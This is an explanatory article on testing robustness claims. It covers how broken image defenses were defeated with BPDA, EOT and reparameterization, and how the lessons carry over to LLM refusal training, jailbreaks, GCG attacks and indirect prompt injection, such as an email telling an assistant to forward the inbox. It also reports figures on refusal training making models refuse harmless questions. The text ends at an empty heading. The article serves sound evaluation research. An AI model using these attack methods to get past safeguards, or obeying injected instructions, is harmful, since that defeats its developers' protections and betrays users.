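# Testing LLM safety claims: what the broken defenses of computer vision teach

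## Adversarial images, refusal training and what a robustness claim says

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model still works as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers were already fooling spam filters this way in 2004. The subject grew into a large field after 2013, when two groups independently used a network's own mathematics to find tiny changes to a picture that flip the network's answer, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) recount in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST.

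*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers soon showed most published defenses against adversarial images did not work as claimed. It attributes much of this to poor testing, because security evaluations are hard to do well and researchers who test their defenses with weak attacks get results that overstate robustness.

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now make similar claims. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests and report how rarely attackers got around the training. To judge such a figure, readers first need to know what it means, which is easier to explain by starting with the image case.

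### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a picture $x$ and returns a probability $f(x)_i$ for each label $i$ on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest probability, $c(x) = \arg\max_i f(x)_i$. Write $c^*(x)$ for the correct label. In this notation, which comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an adversarial example is a second picture $x'$ that lies close to $x$ and gets a wrong answer. A distance $\mathcal{D}$ and a limit $\epsilon$ make "close" exact:

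$$\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c(x') \neq c^*(x)$$

Researchers usually measure the distance between an original image and its altered copy by the largest change to any single color value, written $\ell_\infty$. A digital photo stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every number in the image by up to 8, about 3% of the range. A person still sees the same object in both pictures.

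The definition of an adversarial image needs a limit on how much the attacker can change. Otherwise, an attacker could replace a cat with a dog, and "dog" would be the right answer. Researchers don't expect real attackers to stay within the 8/255 limit. Carlini and colleagues concede that the setting is artificial but defend it as an exercise, because a model that fails against changes this small will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

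To find $x'$, attackers borrow the machinery of training. A network learns by reducing a loss $L$, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to bring the loss down. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to push the loss up. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the field's reference attack:

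$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss, where $y$ is the correct label. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same small step $\alpha$. Then $\Pi$ clips the result back into $\mathcal{S}$, the set of allowed changes. If the limit is 8 and the step is 2, a value that keeps moving up reaches +8 after four steps, and clipping then holds it there while other values continue to change. The method is called descent because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on the defense.

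PGD follows gradients to increase a model's loss, so it can stop at a local maximum well below the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This was reasonable for the networks they examined, whose gradients helped attacks find adversarial images, but many later defenses did not have such useful gradients.

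### Threat models

A threat model specifies an attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker may change. For images, the goal may be to cause any wrong label or, which is harder, one particular wrong label. The 8/255 limit restricts what the attacker may change.

Evaluations differ most in what they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's weights, which PGD needs to compute gradients back through the network. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. They can estimate gradients from the returned probabilities, trace the boundary between two labels, or build the attack on a different model and hope it carries over. Vassilev and colleagues add a gray-box category for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights.

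Carlini and colleagues defend giving attackers a model's weights, even when the model runs on a company's servers. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography under which designers assume that the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a key. Robustness to white-box attacks also implies robustness to black-box ones, but the reverse is not true.

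An attack must also stay within the threat model to disprove a robustness claim. If researchers claim robustness to changes of up to 8/255, people may learn something useful about the defense from an image altered by 40/255, but that image does not disprove the claim.

### Refusal training

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it is given, harmful or not. Refusal training then fine-tunes it to decline harmful requests. Developers use several methods for this, often one after another.

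The simplest is supervised. Developers pair harmful requests with written refusals, mix these pairs into a larger set of ordinary requests with helpful answers, and train the model to reproduce the answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y$ the target answer, $\mathcal{D}$ the mixed training set (no longer a distance), and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that the model gives to each next piece of the answer. The formula does not refer to harm, and the model learns to imitate refusals just as it does any other text. Even so, the method works with surprisingly little data. The same paper cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the model then answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely.

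Preference training shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same request and makes the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them, and the first model learns what the scores reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used to teach its ChatGPT models to either comply fully with a request or refuse it outright. The result was brittle, because OpenAI's model o3 had learned more about how bad requests sound than about which answers are dangerous. It answered a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance but refused a blunter question that sought the same information.

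For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ scores helpfulness and $s$ scores safety, each from 0 to 1. A plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. In a controlled comparison, this change made answers to ambiguous requests safer, while answers to openly malicious ones stayed about as safe as before.

The choice of refusal training method matters a good deal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three small open models with each of three methods and reported attack success rates, the share of harmful requests on which an attack got the model to help. For Llama-3.1-8B, on 420 prompts from the StrongREJECT collection, the rate was 65.5% before any refusal training, 34.3% after supervised training, 6.7% when the supervised examples also included reasoning about safety, and 1.2% after preference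 training. On 2,000 prompts from another collection, WildJailbreak, attacks still succeeded against the preference-trained model 21.8% of the time. Training also made the model refuse more harmless questions that merely sound alarming, from 6.0% before training to between 34.4% and 59.6% after, depending on the method.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model help with a request it has learned to refuse, and the attacker is the user who types it. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone else hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model reads and follows them. A user might ask for a summary of the day's mail, and one message might contain an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and say it is possible because language models take in data and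 instructions through the same channel.

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about both problems, devoted a blog post to the distinction, and complained in a note on *Adversarial Machine Learning* that an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy classified jailbreaks as prompt injection.

The difference affects what refusal training can be expected to do. Forwarding an email is harmless in itself, so a model that has learned only to refuse dangerous requests has no reason to refuse an injected instruction to forward one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a critique of security research on language models, that injections are convenient to evaluate because the goal is often concrete. In this case, the evaluator can check whether the email was sent.

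### The form of a robustness claim

Stripped down, a robustness claim has this form: for every input that the threat model allows, the model does not fail. For a classifier and $n$ test pictures, robust accuracy is the share for which that is true:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\{\, i : c(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \in \Delta \,\}\Big|$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes. The words "for every" carry all the difficulty. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of very small photos, consists of 3,072 numbers. Under a limit of 8/255 each can take up to 17 values, so the allowed versions of one picture can run to $17^{3072}$, a number with about 3,780 digits. Nobody can check them all, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of image defenses, note that computing the exact figure is intractable in general.

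So evaluators run an attack and count the pictures it fails to break. If PGD breaks 400 pictures out of 1,000, the reported robust accuracy is 60%. The 400 failures are certain, because the evaluator has a counterexample for each. For the other 600, the evaluator knows only that this attack didn't find one. A better attack could break some of them, so 60% is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Mathematical proofs of robustness, where they are available, give a lower bound, which is often far below the true figure.

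Athalye and colleagues describe the resulting asymmetry, in which an attacker has to find only one way through while a defender has to show that none exists. Ordinary testing helps the defender very little. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker searches for it deliberately.

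A language model's attack success rate also describes only the prompts used to test it. In experiments by Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, preference training brought Gemma-2-9B's attack success rate to 0.0% on the 420 StrongREJECT prompts. On the 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts, the same model's rate was 3.4%, or roughly 68 successful attacks.

A single successful attack refutes the claim that no allowed input can defeat a defense, but only if people agree that this was the claim. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a reported jailbreak, and the company then withdrew the model from the public altogether. The administration stressed how credible its informant was. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak",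 meaning one that works only for some requests. Such a jailbreak refutes the claim that nobody can jailbreak the model, but it may not refute the weaker claim that no single jailbreak gives access to everything the model can do.

Overstated robustness is the gap between the robust accuracy originally reported for a defense and its robust accuracy under the best known attack, on the same test inputs and within the same threat model. The leaderboard of Croce and colleagues lists the figures for this comparison side by side: robust accuracy under its standard set of four attacks, and the "best known" figure after any stronger attack that someone has contributed. For the top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021, these were 66.58% and 66.56%, a gap of 0.02 percentage points. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for their CIFAR-10 network in 2017, and the claim held up the next year when Athalye and colleagues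 attacked the same defense and measured 47%. Several other defenses in the Athalye study fell to 0%. For a language model, the gap is the attack success rate under the best known attack minus the reported rate. Both calculations give a minimum, since stronger attacks may exist than the best one known today.

Set side by side, the two claims look like this:

| | Image classifier | Language model with refusal training |
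|---|---|---|
| Input | A test picture with a known correct label, plus a small change | Any text the attacker cares to write, in one message or many |
| Limit | A fixed distance, such as 8/255 per pixel value | None that researchers agree on |
| Failure | The answer differs from the correct label | The model gives help it should have refused |
| Measurement | Robust accuracy: share of pictures still right under attack | Attack success rate: share of harmful requests on which the attack works |

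Rando and colleagues explain the missing limit by what each claim protects. A classifier's correct answer depends on the picture, so the attacker has to keep the picture recognizable. A harmful answer is harmful whatever text produced it, so an attacker trying to elicit one has nothing to preserve. Failure is also harder to determine for a language model. A classifier's error can be found by comparing two labels, but a person or another model has to judge whether a written response counts as harmful help. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the judge can move one attack's success rate from 96.0% to 2.7%. Test collections also differ in the harms they cover and the attacks they include, and for these reasons *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns against comparing success rates across benchmarks.

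## Obfuscated gradients: how image defenses looked robust without being so

Weak attacks make defenses look more robust than they are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images and got past every one. The next year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine new defenses and found that seven made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

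### Ten detectors

A detector flags pictures that look altered so that the system can reject them, without changing the classifier's label. The ten detectors came from seven papers. Some used a second network to separate natural pictures from adversarial ones, while others ran statistical tests on the pixels or on the classifier's inner layers.

Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than most of the original papers had. It looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, by minimizing

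$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x')$$

The term $\ell(x')$ is low once the network favors the wrong label, and the constant $c$ sets the term's weight relative to the size of the change. Robustness was therefore measured by how large a change the attack needed, not by accuracy when the size of the change is limited to a fixed amount.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was there. One of them caught 99% of the adversarial images from two older, simpler attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner managed to train caught 81%, and it also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. Another detector relied on a real statistical difference that was peculiar to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The border pixels in MNIST images are almost always exactly 0, and typical attacks change them.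 The difference disappeared on the color photos of CIFAR-10.

For an attacker who knows the detector, Carlini and Wagner folded detector and classifier into one network. Suppose the classifier gives scores $Z_F(x)_i$ to $N$ labels, and the detector's score $Z_D(x)$ is positive for suspicious pictures. The combined network keeps the $N$ scores and adds one more label, "adversarial":

$$G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

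$G$ returns the extra label exactly when the detector flags the input. An ordinary attack that makes $G$ return any other label therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. This attack succeeded every time against one detector, and the average change it needed on MNIST rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

The same method failed against a detector that ran the network 30 times, each time with random parts switched off, and flagged pictures whose answers varied. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images, which could have been taken as evidence of robustness. Carlini and Wagner attributed the failure to their loss function, whose terms were on such different scales that no constant $c$ could balance them. They then took several copies of the network, fixed a different random pattern in each, and searched for a picture that fooled all the copies at once. This got past the detector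 98% of the time. The detector did make attacks harder, increasing the change needed on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, but people still could not see the change.

### Nine defenses at one conference

Athalye and colleagues counted 13 papers on defenses at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. Nine of them claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The team attacked all nine, each under the threat model stated in its paper. In a conference talk, Athalye and Carlini (2018) said that the team had first reproduced the original claims against the original, weak attacks and had shown the results to the papers' authors. These checks matter because a faulty copy of a defense would also be easy to break.

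Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

Leaving attackers without useful gradients does not make a model robust. Researchers already called this "gradient masking", including when a network happens to learn misleading gradients during training. Athalye and colleagues introduced "obfuscated gradients" for the narrower case in which the design of the defense guarantees the problem.

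### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A defense shatters gradients when it includes a step whose gradient does not exist or is wrong. For example, if a defense rounds every pixel value before classification, a tiny change to the picture usually leaves the rounded values the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to move in.

Write the defended classifier as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the rounding step. By the chain rule, its gradient is the gradient of $f$, taken at the rounded picture, multiplied by the derivative of $g$. The gradient of $f$ is fine, and only the derivative of $g$ is useless. But a cleaning step has to leave the picture looking much the same, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the function that returns $x$ unchanged has derivative 1. Athalye and colleagues put that 1 in place of the useless derivative:

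$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass and uses a smooth stand-in only on the backward pass, to compute the gradient. The general version works on any layer that is hard to differentiate, and the stand-in can be any smooth function that approximates that layer.

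A picture with two pixels shows the arithmetic. Let the values be $x = (0.48, 0.62)$, let $g$ round each to the nearest tenth, and let the classifier return "cat" whenever this score is positive:

$$s(u) = 3u_1 - 2u_2 - 0.15$$

The attacker wants a negative score and may change each value by up to 0.08. Rounding gives $(0.5, 0.6)$ and a score of 0.15, so the answer is "cat". Moving the first pixel from 0.48 to 0.481 leaves the score at 0.15, which is why the true gradient is zero. Under BPDA, the attacker uses the gradient of $s$ instead, which is $(3, -2)$. To lower the score, the first pixel must go down and the second up. With steps of 0.02:

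| Step | Picture | After rounding | Score with rounding | Score without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.48, 0.62) | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.64) | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 2 | (0.44, 0.66) | (0.4, 0.7) | −0.35 | −0.15 |

After two steps the defended classifier gets the picture wrong, and each value has moved by only 0.04. The last column shows why the forward pass has to use the real defense. An attacker who ignored the rounding would stop after step 1, thinking the attack had worked, while the defended classifier still returned "cat". Athalye and colleagues saw the same problem at full scale when they used the stand-in on both passes. The attack failed completely on one defense and was many times less effective on another. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an attack with true gradients, because each of its steps is slightly inaccurate.

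The same trick defeats JPEG compression, which people had proposed as a defense because it discards fine detail. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), shows this in a few lines of code. The forward pass compresses and decompresses the picture, and the backward pass leaves the gradient unchanged.

### Thermometer encoding

One of the seven defenses was thermometer encoding. Its designers started from the theory that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave in a largely linear way, and they wanted to break that linearity. They replaced each color value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a row of $l$ ones and zeros:

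$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so do 0.61 and 0.69. The row fills up like the column in a thermometer, in jumps.

Buckman and colleagues (2018) knew that ordinary gradient descent could not handle encoded inputs, so they built a substitute attack that works on the encoded values, and they used it for adversarial training too. Their paper, *Thermometer Encoding*, reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16%. Athalye and colleagues ran the substitute attack themselves and also got about 80%.

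The original evaluation already gave reason to doubt the white-box results. When the designers tested the thermometer model on adversarial images made on a different network, its accuracy fell to 67%, lower than under the white-box attack. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one who never looked at it, so the white-box attack must have been badly flawed.

To repair it, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with ramps:

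$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1)$$

Each entry is 0 below its threshold and rises steadily above it, so it has a usable slope. Rounding every positive entry up to 1 recovers the original encoding. (The paper prints a rounding-*down* function here, which must be a slip, because it would turn nearly every entry into 0.) With the real encoding on the forward pass and the ramps on the backward pass, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. The accuracy of a thermometer model without adversarial training fell to 0%, from 50% against the substitute attack.

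Adversarial training alone, as done by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack at the same limit, compared with 30% when the thermometer encoding was added. The encoding had therefore made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against the substitute attack, which was too weak to teach it to withstand a stronger one. The same weak attack had also made the defense look more robust than it was in the original evaluation.

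### Stochastic gradients and averaging

A defense can also use randomness to hide its gradient. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) resized each picture to a random size and placed it at a random position on a slightly larger black canvas before classifying it. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. An attacker who computes the gradient for one combination learns how to fool the classifier under that combination, but the next run will almost certainly use another.

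Xie and colleagues considered attackers who knew about the randomness. Their strongest attack fixed 21 patterns in advance and searched for a change that worked on all of them. It cut the accuracy of Inception-v3, a standard classifier, to 32.8%. They called an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible" and said it "may not even converge".

But an attacker does not need to go through all the patterns. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that the defense picks the transformation $t$. What the attacker wants to change is the classifier's *average* output, with each pattern weighted by its probability. An average is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

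$$\nabla \sum_{t} p(t)\, f(t(x)) = \sum_{t} p(t)\, \nabla f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla f(t_i(x))$$

In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker draws $k$ random transformations, averages their gradients, takes one step, and then draws again. If single gradients have a spread of $\sigma$ around the true average, the average of $k$ of them has a spread of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. This spread does not depend on the number of possible patterns, so twelve thousand patterns are no harder to average over than a hundred if their gradients are equally noisy.

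Using EOT, Athalye and colleagues cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. Their attack could change each value by at most 8/255, while the earlier attack, which had left accuracy at 32.8%, could change it by up to 10/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong ten times out of ten. They thought the earlier attack had overfitted to its 21 fixed patterns. EOT avoids this by drawing new patterns at every step.

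Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, was broken in much the same way. Its designers had tested it only with attacks that take a single gradient step. robust-ml, a website that tracks claims about defenses, lists the defense's original accuracy as 51% on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 4/255. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step, fixed a numerical problem from dividing by numbers close to zero, and reduced the accuracy to 9% at almost the same limit.

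More randomness might still make averaging take too much computation. In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues describe a defense called Barrage of Random Transforms, which picks several of 25 image operations and applies them in random order. Picking just five allows about 6.4 million sequences. Attackers who averaged over 10 or 40 samples did not bring its accuracy to zero, and Mucsányi and colleagues count it among the best defenses as of 2023. It is unclear whether the defense is robust or 40 samples are too few for gradients that noisy.

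### Vanishing gradients and a change of variable

Some defenses clean a picture by running a network over it repeatedly, which can leave an attacker without a usable gradient. The chain rule multiplies together one factor for each pass. If each factor is 0.9, a hundred passes shrink the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, and if each is 1.1, they multiply it by about 14,000.

PixelDefend, a defense of this type, used a model of natural images to replace each input with a more probable picture nearby. The PixelDefend paper dismissed attacking the whole system at once because the gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. It reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to compute gradients as if the cleaning step returned the picture unchanged, and accuracy dropped to 9%.

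They also proposed a more elegant way around such loops, called reparameterization. Let $g$ be the cleaning loop, and suppose the attacker can find a smooth function $h$ whose outputs are already clean, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. The attacker then stops searching over pictures $x$ and searches over $z$, with $x = h(z)$:

$$f(g(x)) = f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$$

The loop has dropped out, and the gradient only has to pass through $h$ once.

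Defense-GAN was the natural target. It relies on a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture of a digit. To classify an input, it looks for the $z$ whose picture comes closest to that input and classifies the generated picture instead. The hope is that a generator trained on natural digits will draw a natural digit, without the attacker's changes. Here $G$ itself can serve as $h$, so Athalye and colleagues minimized

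$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

The search succeeded every time, so the generator could produce adversarial digits and the principle behind the defense was wrong. The average change was only moderately larger than for an unprotected network, 0.0027 against 0.0019.

Defense-GAN worked better in practice than in principle because it doesn't find the closest generated picture exactly. This error, which nobody had designed as protection, changed the adversarial digits just enough that they no longer fooled the classifier. Athalye and colleagues fell back on BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time, so Defense-GAN is the one defense they broke only partly.

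### The results

The table compares the accuracy reported in the original papers with the accuracy left after the new attacks. Most of the original figures are quoted from Athalye and colleagues, and the one for activation pruning is from robust-ml. Unless the table notes otherwise, the limit applies to each color value on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.031 is about 8/255.

| Defense | Test pictures | Limit | Gradients | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under new attack |
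|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.01 (normalized $\ell_2$) | Shattered, partly stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Shattered | None (a detector) | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | Stochastic | 51% | 9% |
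| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | Vanishing | Over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Usable | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | Usable | 16% | 15% |

The five input transformations included JPEG compression and quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of other pictures. Some are both random and non-differentiable, so the attack combined EOT with BPDA. The designers had credited much of the transformations' success to the attacker not knowing the random choices.

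Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how a picture's nearest neighbors are spaced. Including it among the broken defenses is slightly unfair, because the paper that introduced it proposed it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. The paper did test an adaptive attack against it, which succeeded 0% of the time. Athalye and colleagues fooled a detector based on this measure without adapting their attack to it. They made adversarial images that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, and the detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified pictures.

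Both defenses whose reported accuracy held up when retested used adversarial training and left the gradients usable. For cascade adversarial training, the reported figure was only 16%, because its designers had already tested it with a strong attack.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five symptoms that suggest a defense has stopped the attack from finding adversarial examples without eliminating them. Each should be impossible, or nearly so, if the attack is working properly.

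1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An attack that takes many small steps can go at least as far as one that takes a single large step, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. The tables of Xie and colleagues show this pattern. A one-step attack produced the 32.8%, while two iterative attacks left accuracy at 62.9% and 81.3%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the iterative attacks were looking for the smallest change that works, but the gap should have raised questions.
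2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. An attacker with the weights can always ignore them and do whatever a black-box attacker does. Thermometer encoding, with 67% against 80%, is the clearest case.
3. Attacks without any limit fail to reach 100% success. If attackers may change the picture as much as they like, they can swap it for a picture of something else. Defense-GAN's designers allowed unlimited changes, and their attack still fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time.
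4. Random guessing finds adversarial examples. Trying 100,000 random changes is about the crudest search there is. It should not turn up anything in a region where a gradient attack came back empty-handed.
5. A larger limit does not help the attacker. Every change allowed under a limit of 8/255 is also allowed under 16/255, so success can only go up, and for a much larger limit it should go up a lot.

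Two items on the list refer to a limit on how much the attacker can change the input. Attacks on language models usually have no such limit, so the list needs some rethinking before anyone applies it to text.

Researchers still use these checks. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) evaluates defenses that clean images of the web pages AI agents act on. To test for masked gradients, it raised the attack's limit on pixel changes from 8/255 to 128/255 on ten pages, and accuracy under two of the defenses fell to 30% and 35%. Accuracy should fall as the limit rises, but these figures are somewhat suspect. With a limit of 128/255, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat gray, and then no defense can do better than guessing. If guessing would score well below 30% on these pages, the attack was not yet at full strength. A separate check in the paper suggests this for one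 of the two defenses, because accuracy fell by another 15 percentage points when the attack ran longer on 20 pages.

### A defense that passed the checks

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a test. If a defense showed none of the signs, they concluded that its robustness was real.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection. This defense adds random noise inside the network and learns during adversarial training how much to add. Its designers had checked it for the five signs and found none. Popovic and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on 100 classes of ImageNet photos, with and without the noise, and attacked each version with ten steps of PGD from five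 random starting points. They then attacked the noisy versions again, averaging 25 gradients at every step.

| Limit | No noise, PGD | With noise, PGD | With noise, PGD and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to add almost ten percentage points of accuracy at the larger limit. When the attacker averages over the noise, the noisy network is less accurate than the plain one. The same reversal appeared with all five variants of the noise tested on this network, and with three more on a network of a different design, though the differences there were smaller.

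The checklist misses this because every sign compares one attack with another. Noise of this kind weakens the gradient without destroying it, so all gradient-based attacks become somewhat less effective and their expected ranking doesn't change. In the experiments at 4/255, for example, a one-step attack left the noisy network with 71.24% accuracy, while PGD reduced it to 60.60%. The iterative attack was stronger, as expected, so the comparison showed no sign of a problem. Although any of the five signs is good evidence that an attack has failed, the absence of all five is little evidence that the attack was strong.

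Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checks, but concede that even this may not catch everything. Diffusion purification supports their view. It adds noise to a picture, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise in many small steps, which ideally removes the attacker's changes too. As with PixelDefend, the attacker has to compute a gradient through a long loop, and storing every intermediate calculation takes more memory than most researchers have. The evaluation of DiffPure, an early version, therefore used approximate gradients, and reported 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

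Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoided the memory problem by saving only the picture at each step and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. This gives exact gradients but takes more computing time. An attack using these gradients and averaging over the noise lowered accuracy to 45.69%, or 42.75% when the defense pooled its answer over 50 cleaned copies of each picture.

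Du and colleagues include BPDA among the approximations that have made purification defenses look more robust than they are. BPDA broke thermometer encoding in 2018, but it can be too weak to break a newer defense. When BPDA finds no adversarial image, its approximate gradient may have pointed in the wrong direction.

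## When a failed gradient attack says little about a language model

Every language model reads text as discrete tokens, which gives an attacker poor gradients even when nobody has added a defense. With images, Athalye and colleagues traced useless gradients to particular design choices, such as rounding or random resizing, and worked around them. A gradient attack can fail against a language model that people jailbreak easily by hand, so the failure is weak evidence that refusal training works.

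### Tokens as a gradient obstacle

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. Everything after the lookup is smooth, so an attacker with the weights can compute how the loss would change if those numbers moved slightly. When PGD changes a pixel from 120 to 122, the result is still a picture. But an embedding that has moved slightly no longer matches any token, so nobody could type it.

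Attackers instead use the gradient to guess the effect of swapping whole tokens. If $e_a$ is the embedding of the current token and $e_b$ that of a possible replacement, then

$$L(e_b) \approx L(e_a) + (e_b - e_a)^\top \nabla L(e_a)$$

One gradient gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. *ADAPT* (2026), which studies prompts that activate chosen features inside a model, explains that the estimate assumes the gradient at the current token predicts the effect of swapping it for another. But a gradient is only reliable close to the point where it is computed, and the embeddings of two tokens can be far apart.

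BPDA, which defeated defenses that rounded pixel values in images, doesn't solve this. It relies on the non-differentiable step barely changing its input, but replacing an arbitrary embedding with that of the nearest real token can change it a lot.

The best-known gradient attack on text is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It uses the gradient estimate only to shortlist token swaps, then runs the model on each candidate to measure the loss exactly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that the attack usually takes 500 steps with 512 trials each, or 256,000 runs of the model, to choose 20 tokens. They call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable".

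Researchers disagree about how much the gradient helps. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) compared GCG's search with an unguided version and found that their average loss curves were very close. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) measured attack success on Llama 3 8B and found that random swaps did consistently worse than swaps chosen with a gradient. The gradient probably helps somewhat, but far less than it does with images.

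### A target that stands in for harm

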